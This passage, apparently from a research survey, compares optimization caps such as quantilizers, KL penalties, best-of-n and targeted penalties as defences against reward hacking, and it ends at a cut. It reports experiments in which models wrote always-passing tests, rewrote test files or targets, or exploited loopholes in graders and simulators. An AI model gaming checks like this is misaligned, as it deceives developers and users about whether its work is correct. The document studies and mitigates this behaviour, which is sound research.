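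Gans shows that as the KL penalty weakens, the model ends up always giving answer C, so the average true value of its answers falls to 0.4, compared with 0.743 for the base model. Gans does not discuss quantilizers, so the figures below come from a separate calculation that applies the quantilizer's rule to the three answers.

| Quantile setting q | Chance of answer C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
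|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.51 | 4% | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

At q = 0.51 the quantilizer discards answer B and keeps the other two. Loosening the cap from there to q = 0.02 raises the proxy score by only 0.02 but more than halves the true value. When q is below about 0.064, the quantilizer does worse than plain imitation.

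Average true value also peaks under the other caps. With best-of-n, it peaks at 0.84 when n = 4, and from n = 19 onward it is lower than for a single ordinary draw. With a KL penalty, it peaks at about 0.86 when the coefficient β is about 0.035.

### Overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton looked for such peaks in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring true value would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimized a language model against the proxies, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-n. The gold score rose at first, then fell.

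For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in gold score with the formula

d × (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data used to train it.

The formula also shows how much an operator loses by missing the peak. The peak is at log d = a/b − 1, where the slope is zero. Because d is the square root of the divergence, stopping at a quarter of the peak's divergence halves d and keeps 85% of the best possible gain. Going to four times the peak's divergence doubles d and keeps only 61%. At about 2.7 times the peak's d, the whole gain is gone. An operator who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early.

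Some newer methods train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits these methods well. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the trained model's answers were better. Correcting for a bias toward long answers did not remove the decline and may have made it worse.

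### How many samples to draw

Best-of-n suffers from the winner's curse, a term from the study of auctions for a winning bidder's overestimate of an item's worth. The proxy usually overrates the output it ranks first.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, analysed when this makes a larger n harmful. They describe each output by its percentile u in the proxy ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. If v(u) is the average true value at percentile u, then best-of-n has an average true value of

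∫ v(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the factor u^(n−1) moves almost all the weight to the top of the ranking. If the outputs there are poor, the average eventually falls. The decline starts at a value of n that Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold.

According to their theorem, as n grows, average true value either moves in one direction or reverses once. They state this for any bounded, non-negative true value, which is too general. Suppose true value is 0 in the bottom half of the proxy ranking, 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles, 0 between the 90th and 99th, and 1 again in the top 1%. The average rises to 0.63 at n = 3, falls to 0.29 at n = 25, and then rises toward 1. The conclusion holds if true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. Without that condition, a decline at moderate n does not prove that the best n is smaller.

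Even a small flaw in how the proxy ranks the top responses can matter. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses. Once n reached about 50, a tuned version of soft best-of-n gave about 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-n.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how much of the decline comes from the proxy and how much from the selection method. Their answer uses ε, the root-mean-square error of the proxy on outputs from the base model, and C, which measures how far a selection method departs from that model. C is the ratio of an output's probability under the method to its probability under the base model, averaged over the outputs that the method selects.

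They proved that every selection method has tasks on which it falls short of a better policy by at least ¼ × √C × ε, where C measures how far the better policy departs from the base model. More computation cannot remove this loss. Best-of-n can come close to this minimum loss if n is well chosen and the base model gives good answers often enough, but it does worse if n is too large.

The same two quantities limit a quantilizer's error. Its C is at most 1/q, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average error of its scores is at most ε/√q. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores of the selected actions are wrong by an average of at most 0.16 when q = 0.1 and at most 0.5 when q = 0.01.

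Huang and colleagues also designed a selection method that penalizes C directly, which limits rare outputs much more strictly than a KL penalty does. In the earlier example, raising a loophole's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 adds only 0.83 to the KL divergence but raises C from 1 to about 1,000. The researchers compared the method with best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As n grew, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, but the new method's accuracy did not fall. The new method uses extra samples to approximate a fixed, capped distribution more closely, so drawing more of them does not loosen the cap.

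### A test with robots

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-n on a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a trained policy proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A second simulator predicted the result of each one and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence. The researchers deliberately added errors to the scoring simulator. It either placed objects in the wrong positions, typically off by about 10 centimetres along each axis, or modelled the arm as responding too weakly or too strongly.

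Across all 60 tasks, more search still helped slightly. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the share of runs that finished the task safely from 43.8% to 47.0% and lowered the share with a safety violation from 10.3% to 9.1%. With an accurate scoring simulator, the same increase brought safe completions to 49.8% and violations to 4.5%.

On some tasks, results got worse with more candidates. When the scoring simulator made the arm too responsive, safe completion on one group of human-safety tasks fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the simulator's positions were wrong, safe completion on a soda-handover task fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers chose these cases because they show the effect, and each soda figure comes from only ten runs.

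They also tried soft selection, which draws one of the 75 candidates at random but favours higher scores. When the simulator made the arm too weak, a fairly strong preference for high scores led to 53.0% of runs finishing safely, compared with 48.7% for always taking the top score. When it made the arm too responsive, a somewhat weaker preference led to 52.2%, compared with 47.8%. A very weak preference lost most of the improvement over the unassisted policy. The peak argument predicts this pattern, but each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way.

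Considering only the candidates that the simulator predicted to be safe did not solve the problem. Khattar and colleagues found that when the simulator got positions wrong, this filtered selection still chose an unsafe action in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. A larger search finds more actions that the simulator wrongly predicts to be safe, and no rule that relies on the same predictions can remove them.

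### When a KL penalty fails

Whether true value peaks as optimization gets stronger depends on the kind of errors the proxy makes. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus an unrelated error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of a score's excess above the mean is then true value. The top tenth of outputs by proxy score has an average true value 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the top hundredth averages 1.88 above it. In this case true value keeps rising with stronger optimization, so every tightening of the cap gives up some of it.

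*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that weakening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit if the proxy's errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more true value than the base model.

A heavy-tailed example shows why the penalty fails. Suppose that errors larger than M have a base probability of 1/M², so errors above 10,000 occur once in 100 million draws. A policy that raises their total probability to 1 in 100 increases its average score by at least about 100, with a KL divergence of only about 0.13. A policy that instead gives errors above one million a probability of 1 in 1,000 increases its average score by at least about 1,000, with a divergence of only 0.02. Because the errors are independent of true value, average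 true value doesn't change in either case.

A developer who monitored only the score and the divergence would see a huge improvement with almost no drift from the base model. In this example the optimization is wasted but harmless, though it would do harm if the overrated outputs were also damaging.

Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found a pattern consistent with light-tailed errors. Their result is therefore a warning about future sources of reward and does not explain the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Those declines probably occurred because real errors depend on how unusual an output is. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe strong optimization as pushing a model toward outputs that were scarce in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate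 the score. If the proxy becomes less accurate as outputs move further from that data, true value can peak and then fall even when extreme scores are rare.

### Setting q from the reliability of the score

If the right cap depends on how far the score can be trusted, an operator can measure that first and derive q from the result. One proposal does this in three steps. People label the outcomes of a sample of ordinary actions, including some that the developer keeps out of training. The developer compares the score's predictions with these held-out labels and calculates an upper bound, k, on the average error. The operator then uses the argument behind the k/q guarantee, with errors in the score in place of hidden loss. On average, a quantilizer's scores are wrong by at most k/q, so

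average true value ≥ average proxy score − k/q.

The operator picks the q that maximizes the right-hand side. When the measurement is a bound on the average size of the error, a quantilizer is the best strategy against the worst case. A more elaborate version uses a probability distribution over possible true values and sometimes also avoids the highest-ranked actions because their estimates are too uncertain.

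For normally distributed scores, the method gives these settings, with errors and results in standard deviations of the score.

| Upper bound on average error k | Best q | Guaranteed average above the base |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.026 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.0033 | 2.72 |

Making the score ten times more accurate justifies loosening the cap about seven- or eightfold. The method bases q on evidence, although an operator may still be tempted to go slightly further than the evidence allows.

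The proposal's weak point is measuring k. Ordinary sampling reveals little about the rare errors that a search exploits. If a loophole never appears in N labelled actions, the operator can be 95% confident only that its frequency is below about 3/N. Ruling out a loophole that occurs once in 100,000 actions would take about 300,000 labelled outcomes, all free of it. The proposal also puts all true values between 0 and 1, which limits how bad a disaster can be. If disasters can be much worse than that, a small sampling error can hide a large loss.

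### Why some optimization can beat none

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue on theoretical grounds for an intermediate amount of optimization. Their agent knows its environment and chooses the policy whose outcomes have the highest proxy scores. Their baseline is an "uninformed" policy, chosen without knowledge of the environment or of what people want. A robot with such a policy falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but safe. A highly capable robot that maximizes an arbitrary score may rearrange the world to raise it, which could be far worse.

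Their first theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information a proxy must contain before maximizing it is safe. It assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent of one another and of which outcomes are attainable. The minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second is 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. This second factor appears because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many of them.

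This requirement can be mild or severe, depending on the numbers. Suppose that performance of at least 0.5 counts as safe, that maximizing an arbitrary score achieves about 0.01, and that p is one in a million. The bound is then about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which developers could easily supply. But Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the proxy would need millions or billions of such outcomes. The independence assumption rules out learning about one outcome from another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by grouping outcomes that share the same true value, but the bound can remain very large if each group is hard to reach.

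Their third theorem, Goldilocks' Law, is the one that supports a cap. However few bits the designer can communicate, some proxy, optimized at some positive level of pressure, does better on average than the best uninformed policy. The agent maximizes the proxy minus a KL penalty for departing from a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the policies in the mixture differ in true value.

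The proof concerns the start of optimization, when true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value across the base distribution. Marklund and colleagues construct a proxy by adding independent random noise to a scaled-down version of the true reward. This makes the average covariance positive, so a small amount of optimization must help. The same rule explains the three-answer example, where the covariance is about 0.01 and mild selection raises true value even though the worst answer ranks first.

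The theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that a developer's own proxy will work. It does not locate the peak or show how large the gain is. The baseline, a robot lying on the floor, is also easy to beat. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that constraining a system limits the value it can produce. They consider it an open problem to reduce the risk without that sacrifice, and suggest that agents keep learning people's preferences while working.

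### Better scores move the peak

A cap that gives up nothing today may become costly when the proxy improves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a developer should optimize after training a reward model on M comparisons between answers. In their simplified model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain is at most

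σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithmic term, more optimization cannot raise this limit and may only exploit errors. The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

To test this, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the source of true preferences. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, and it held for both best-of-n and a selection method equivalent to a KL penalty.

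For a quantilizer, the divergence is log(1/q), so the result gives a rule for q. Ten times as many comparisons justify loosening the cap by a factor of about three to ten, depending on whether the better guide is the upper limit or the gain that Aouad and colleagues could guarantee. The benefit is modest. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on the gain from about 4.2 to 5.2 standard deviations. An operator who kept the old cap would give up about a fifth of the gain that the better reward model makes possible.

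### Finding the peak without the true value

The proxy score rises on both sides of the peak, so an operator cannot use it to tell where to stop. Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm, HedgeTune, that finds the best n, but it needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true values. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) extends the idea to combinations of several models, and its method also needs a small set of examples with known true values. Reference solutions can supply these values for mathematics problems, but the true value of a business strategy or a medical policy may not be known for years.

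Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino add that real performance sometimes keeps improving as optimization gets stronger, without reaching a peak. In one of their examples, several models judge which of two answers is correct, and their errors follow a normal distribution. If the system combines the judgements with the right relative weights, accuracy keeps rising as selection becomes stricter. The best rule is then to take the top-scoring answer, and a cap on selection lowers real performance.

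A setting that works on one set of tasks may also fail on another. For each error in how the scoring simulator modeled the robot arm's response, Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for safety and progress on three of their tasks, then tested them on the other 57. When the simulator made the arm too responsive, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. When it made the arm too weak, safe completion fell and violations rose. An operator who sets one cap for many tasks will make it too tight for some and too loose for others, even if it is right on average.

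### The best average can still allow disasters

The setting with the highest average true value is the best choice only if the average is what matters. At q = 0.51 in the three-answer example, the quantilizer gives the worst answer about once in 25 times, compared with once in 50 under imitation. Suppose this answer has a true value of −5 instead of 0.4. Imitation then averages about 0.64 and the quantilizer about 0.67, so q = 0.51 still has the highest average, but it nearly doubles the rate of serious failures.

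The conflict is sharper when disasters are rarer. Suppose scores are normally distributed and accurate, except for one top-scoring action that comes up once in a million base draws and does 100 standard deviations' worth of damage. Loosening the cap from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 raises the average score by 0.91 standard deviations and adds only 0.009 to the average damage. The looser cap is clearly better on average, but over ten million uses it raises the expected number of disasters from 100 to 1,000. If the damage is a faulty report that someone can correct, the looser cap may be worth it. If the damage is a death or another irreversible loss, the operator has reason to choose a cap much tighter than the one with the best average result, even though this gives up real value.

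## Experiments that measure both protection and lost performance

To find out how much performance a cap loses in practice, researchers need a task where they can measure true value as well as the proxy score. They can then tighten or loosen the cap and see how loophole use and real performance both change. The experiments below used small models and mostly artificial loopholes. They suggest that penalizing every departure from the base model can lose much of what training would have added, while penalizing only suspect changes can keep most of it.

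### Quantilizers in two control tasks and a game

Carey ran an early direct test of quantilizers in 2019, using altered versions of three standard simulations. In each one, the agent could see only a proxy score with a known loophole.

| Task | Proxy score | What a full optimizer does | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | Stays on the right-hand hill and never goes to the finish line | 901 |
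| Hopper | Average forward lean | Leans forward and falls over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | In-game score | Traps the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely | 380 |

The true goals were to reach the finish line quickly, to keep hopping forward, and to score well at pinball without trapping the ball. The base distribution was human play. Carey built each quantilizer by ranking the human demonstrations by proxy score, keeping the top fraction q, and training a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared quantilizers with q from 0.5 down to 0.01 against imitation of all the demonstrations and against an agent trained to maximize the proxy.

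In all three tasks, the optimizer got a high proxy score and a low true one, and the quantilizers beat it on true reward. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly outperformed imitation, but those with larger q were not much better than imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The theory predicts a different pattern. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball meets the condition for the k/q guarantee, because there the unscored effects can only be harmful. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the gap. At q = 0.01, the network learns from 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and about four in Video Pinball. A network that has seen four games will probably imitate them badly, so lowering q loosens the cap and also makes the imitation worse. An operator who can draw unlimited samples from a language model does not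 face this shortage, so the results in the two tasks with the fewest demonstrations are weak evidence of how much performance a quantilizer would lose there.

### What a uniform KL penalty costs

More recent experiments use the KL penalty. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. Because of a loophole, the grader accepted a test function that the model had written itself, as long as the function ran without an error, so an empty test earned the same reward as a correct solution. The researchers measured real accuracy with separate tests and counted an answer as reward hacking if it combined a wrong solution with a test that always passed.

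They evaluated each trained model under four system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. The results below are averages over the four prompts.

| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a targeted penalty | 44.2% | under 0.1% |

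The KL penalty stopped the hacking but removed 3.7 of the 4.5 points of accuracy that training had added. Under every system prompt, accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. The differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, whose standard deviation reached 6.3 points in one case. These results are for a single KL coefficient, 0.05, and a weaker penalty might have stopped the hacking with less loss of accuracy.

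Whether the penalty is worth the 3.7-point loss depends on how much harm a disguised failure does. Without the penalty, half of all answers were wrong solutions with a fake test. Suppose a correct solution is worth 1 and an honest failure is worth 0. The penalty is then worthwhile if each disguised failure does more than about 0.07 of damage. A developer who counts only correct solutions would remove the penalty, but a user who has to track down the fake tests would probably keep it.

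*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) measured lost performance in an image generator, SD3.5-Medium. The researchers trained it on two proxies: how accurately it rendered text, and GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers and positions. They measured overall quality with scores that training did not optimize, including HPSv3, a model of human preferences. The starting model scored 9.70 on HPSv3.

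After 600 training steps, the text score had risen from 0.58 to 0.92 without a penalty and to 0.86 with a KL coefficient of 0.01. HPSv3 fell to 8.32 without the penalty and rose to 9.89 with it. After 2,000 steps of GenEval training, the proxy score had risen from 0.63 to 0.94 without the penalty and to 0.81 with it, while HPSv3 was 6.91 without the penalty and 10.17 with it. The penalty thus lowered the final proxy scores by 0.06 and 0.13 but prevented a marked decline in quality. He and colleagues describe this reduction as slower learning. They compared runs of equal length, so more training might recover some of the lost score.

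The researchers also varied the coefficient in a counting task. They trained the model on prompts asking for one to nine objects, then tested it on prompts asking for ten or eleven.

| KL coefficient β | Accuracy on 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 (no penalty) | 77% | 28% | 15% |

Loosening the cap from 0.04 to 0.01 improved results on every measure. Removing it altogether added another 21 points on the trained range but almost nothing on new numbers. For counting in general, the stricter setting therefore hurt performance, while the milder one made almost no difference outside the trained range.

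### When the penalty preserves the loophole

A KL penalty can also leave a model with more reward hacking than it would have without one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) demonstrated this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny transformer of 101,706 parameters that learns to multiply single digits. The task has only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could compute the exact probability of every answer. In one version, the grader accepts the right answer to each problem and one wrong answer, which differs for each problem.

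The starting model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of the answers that the grader accepted were wrong. Training without a KL penalty raised accuracy to 97.8% and cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong to about 2.5%. With a KL coefficient of 0.3, accuracy reached only 82.1% and that share stayed at about 13%.

The result follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which keeps the original ratio between any two answers with the same score. If 13% of accepted answers are wrong at the start, 13% are still wrong at the optimum, and accuracy cannot exceed about 87% no matter how small β is. Ordinary training gets past this limit because the model uses the same weights for every problem. The grader accepts a given wrong answer on one problem but rejects it on the other 63, and those rejections make the model less likely to give that answer on any problem.

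Shared weights have the opposite effect when the grader accepts the same wrong answer to every problem. With one common training algorithm, the share of accepted answers that were wrong then rose by 66 percentage points. A KL penalty would help here because it pulls the model back toward its original mix of right and wrong answers. Its value therefore depends on whether that original mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty.

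### When no single strength works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether any penalty strength could block hacking and still allow legitimate improvement. They used four small grid games with loopholes. In one, Rocks and Diamonds, the agent is meant to deliver diamonds, which earn 1 point per step, and not rocks, which lose 1 point. A switch in the game changes the reward the agent observes for rocks to +10, but the true goal stays the same.

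The experiments compared three agents in each game: a safe agent trained without the loophole, an intended agent trained on the true reward, and a hacking agent trained on the observed reward. Each agent's penalized score was its observed reward minus λ times its divergence from the safe agent, measured over the situations it reached and the actions it took. A useful λ has to be small enough for the intended agent to outscore the safe agent and large enough for the intended agent to outscore the hacking agent.

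Sometimes these two requirements conflict. Suppose the safe agent scores 10, the intended agent scores 20 with a divergence of 2, and the hacking agent scores 50 with a divergence of 4. The intended agent beats the safe one only if λ is below 5, but it beats the hacking one only if λ is above 15, so no λ satisfies both. In general, a workable λ exists only if moving from the safe agent to the intended one adds more reward per unit of divergence than moving from the intended agent to the hacking one. If the hacking agent has the higher observed reward and is no further from the safe agent than the intended one, no λ works.

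Opryshko and colleagues tried two measures of divergence and two ways of turning the agents' learned values into behaviour, which gives 16 combinations over the four games, with ten training runs for each. In nine of the 16 combinations, no run had a workable λ. Absent Supervisor, a game in which a forbidden shortcut goes unpunished when nobody is watching, had a workable λ most often, in 40% to 100% of runs. Rocks and Diamonds had none in any run.

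The test ranks three finished agents and does not train new ones under each penalty, so some λ might still produce a fourth agent that captures part of the improvement without hacking. The test does show that a uniform penalty often cannot pick out the best behaviour, even when the operator can choose a different strength for every run.

### Penalties aimed at suspect changes

Several of these research teams also tried penalizing only some changes, to keep the protection while losing less performance. Their methods differ mainly in how they decide which changes are suspect.

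He et al. compare each generated image's rank in the batch under the proxy with its average rank under two other reward models. If the image ranks much higher under the proxy, its high score is probably spurious. They apply the KL penalty only to the images with the largest gaps, about 10% of the total. They also reset the reference model from time to time and give extra weight to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

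With this method, the text score reached 0.92 and the GenEval score 0.95, eliminating the loss in proxy score. It kept most but not all of the protection. On HPSv3, which is not used to select the suspect images, it preserved about 91% of the uniform penalty's advantage over no penalty in the text task and about 72% in the GenEval task. Without the extra weight for variety, the GenEval figure drops to about 52%. Counting accuracy on ten objects was 38%, compared with 28% for unpenalized training. The method depends on having other reward models that do not share the proxy's mistakes.

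In the coding experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the model under a system prompt that told it to act as an expert Python programmer, but the targeted penalty measured its drift from the starting model only on answers it gave with no system prompt. The idea is that a model's default character influences its behaviour under every prompt, so holding that character in place should stop bad habits from spreading while leaving the model free to learn the task. The developer needs a copy of the starting model and a prompt under which it behaves well, but does not need to recognize any exploit.

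This penalty kept the whole gain in accuracy, and hacking was at most 0.2% under each of the four prompts. When the researchers varied its weight from 0.01 to 1, hacking under those prompts never exceeded 0.7%, while larger weights mainly reduced accuracy. It is less clear why the penalty also prevented hacking under the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it makes the model less likely to stumble on the exploit, so training rarely reinforces it. Their other results fit this explanation. When they fine-tuned the same model directly on examples of reward hacking, a similar penalty cut hacking under other prompts from about 70% to 11% but left it at 74% under the training prompt.

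Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for judgements that the reward model could easily have made the other way. Their training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so an error that puts an answer on the wrong side of that average pushes the model in the wrong direction. For each answer, their method, SignCert-PO, computes Δ, the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move the answer to the other side. It then multiplies the answer's influence on training by

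1 − ε/Δ,

where ε sets how cautious the method is. If ε is 0.5, an answer with Δ = 2 keeps 75% of its influence. An answer with Δ = 0.25 gets a weight of −1, so training pushes it the opposite way.

They tested SignCert-PO mainly on summarizing online posts, with a separate, stronger model judging whether each summary was better than one written by a person. Pythia 1B, a language model with one billion parameters, won 15.7% of these comparisons before reinforcement learning and 21.0% after ordinary training with a KL coefficient of 0.01. With SignCert-PO and the same coefficient, it won 60.0%. Stopping ordinary training early would not have closed the gap, because even its peak quality was below the final quality with SignCert-PO. At a coefficient of 0.001, however, quality collapsed with or without SignCert-PO, so the method can supplement a KL penalty but not replace it.

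SignCert-PO adds almost no computing time and needs only the reward model's final layer and the answers. But Ono and colleagues chose each method's settings by its win rate according to the stronger judge. A developer without such a judge would have to choose settings another way and might see a smaller benefit.

If a developer can recognize an exploit, the simplest remedy is to lower the reward for it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built an arithmetic puzzle in which the model edits two files, one for its solution and one containing the test. The model can solve the puzzle, or it can cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test so that it always passes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, and about 1.2% of those solutions cheated. After reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model cheated in 96% of its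 answers.

The researchers then reduced the reward for a successful cheat from 1 to 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties held cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the share of puzzles the model really solved kept rising. Instructions that forbade tampering suppressed cheating faster but hurt performance much more. The share of puzzles really solved fell to zero under the stricter wording and was near 40% under the milder wording.

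A larger p works better partly because training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose cheating is still rare and the model honestly solves a puzzle in a share s of its attempts. The average reward is then about s, so training discourages a cheat only if 1 − p is less than s. With p = 0.75, training discourages cheating on puzzles the model solves more than a quarter of the time. With p = 0.25, it does so only on puzzles the model solves more than three-quarters of the time, and it still encourages cheating on harder ones.

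This penalty corrects the score rather than limiting optimization, so it reduces performance little where it works. It requires a reliable detector. In this environment a simple comparison of the files is enough, because every cheat changes something that the model should have left alone. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning kept cheating near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any condition. However, the developer had to check every example for correctness once, in advance.

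Opryshko and colleagues screen experiences before the agent learns from them. When an experience brings a surprising reward, their method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with the experience and one without. It scores both copies using the agent's current estimate of what is valuable, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. An agent that has already learned to value diamonds will reject experiences that would teach it to push rocks.

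Across the four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, the screened agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. Screening slowed training on the robot tasks by a factor of 1.8 to 4.2. It also needs some initial experience without hacking, which for the grid games came from versions without the loophole. If the agent already values the loophole at that stage, the screen does not block it. A simpler alternative, which kept the reward estimates from the initial experience fixed, matched the agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks but failed where those estimates were wrong.

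A similar approach can limit misaligned behaviour that a model picks up from its training data. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, fine-tuned models on number sequences written by a model that had been told to behave maliciously. The sequences looked harmless, yet the fine-tuned model gave misaligned replies 29.55% of the time. The researchers then measured how far the model moved along the direction that separates the malicious prompt's effect from that of neutral prompts, and penalized it only when it left a narrow range. Misaligned replies fell to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task. The experiment did not involve reward hacking, and the method requires the developer to know which trait to guard against.

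Liu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by other researchers that points to a weakness of such narrow controls. Blocking selected internal features suppressed misalignment in short training runs, but the misalignment later returned, apparently through other features. The cauldron-filling AI got around its weight limit in a similar way.

### Which caps are expensive

The cap that reduced performance most in these experiments was a strong, uniform KL penalty for moving away from a weak reference model. It lost about 82% of the gain from training in coding, 42% and 18% in the two main image tasks, and 29% in multiplication. The coding figure is the least certain because the total gain was only 4.5 points. The image figures are based on proxy scores, so they probably overstate the loss in real quality.

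Such a penalty sacrifices a lot of performance because it grows with the model's distance from the reference model, whether the change is useful or harmful. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on some kind of problem from 5% to 90%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is about 2.4, nearly three times the 0.83 that the loophole in the earlier worked example added when it became ten thousand times as likely. The penalty is therefore larger for the useful change than for the dangerous one. This happens more often when the model has more left to learn, so uniform penalties should reduce performance least when the reference model is already good at the task.

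The targeted methods lose less performance because they use extra information, and they protect only as well as that information allows. A second reward model is no help if it makes the same mistake as the first. Ono and colleagues cite earlier work in which groups of reward models still rewarded superficial features because every model in the group scored them highly. The targeted methods also put no ceiling like k/q on the harm from a rare loophole that nobody anticipated. They seem to offer a good tradeoff when failures are frequent enough to study and easy enough to correct, but a worse one when a single failure could be catastrophic.

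### How far the results carry over to larger models

The language models in these experiments had between one and eight billion parameters, apart from the tiny multiplication model. The arithmetic behind the results does not depend on model size, but the percentages could be very different at other sizes.

The tendency to hack varied widely even among small models. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on the same slightly contaminated data. During reinforcement learning, cheating peaked at 80% to 90% in two of them, one with seven billion parameters and one with eight billion. It stayed below 20% in two smaller models, but another model with eight billion parameters barely cheated. Model family and earlier training evidently matter as well as size.

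The benefit of targeting may shrink as reward models improve. In summarization, SignCert-PO's advantage over ordinary training was 39 points for Pythia 1B and about 8 for Pythia 2.8B. It was about one point for Qwen2.5 3B, which already won 90% of its comparisons under ordinary training. In these tests, larger models were trained with larger reward models. A powerful model trained against a much weaker reward model could benefit more from targeting, as Pythia 1B did.

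Larger models will probably also find exploits that are harder to spot. The cheats in *Countdown-Code* were visible edits to a file within a single answer, and Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge that their environment does not cover hidden exploits spread over many steps. Training runs at large companies may last much longer than the 200 updates in the coding experiment. In the image experiment, extending the targeted method from 600 to 1,400 steps raised the text score from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the untrained GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.60.

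A more capable starting model has less left to learn on many tasks, so a uniform penalty reduces performance less. But if the model already knows how to exploit its graders, a penalty for moving away from the starting model helps to preserve that habit, as it preserved the wrong answers in the multiplication experiment. A developer could measure both effects before training by checking how often the starting model solves the task honestly and how often it cheats.

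## What AI developers have done with the KL penalty

The KL penalty is the closest thing to an optimization cap that AI developers have used widely. It was a routine part of training on human preferences, but in 2025 many teams that trained models to reason stopped using it, mostly because they thought it unnecessary or found that it limited performance. Their choices are some of the best available evidence of what developers do when a cap seems to reduce performance.

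### Training on human preferences

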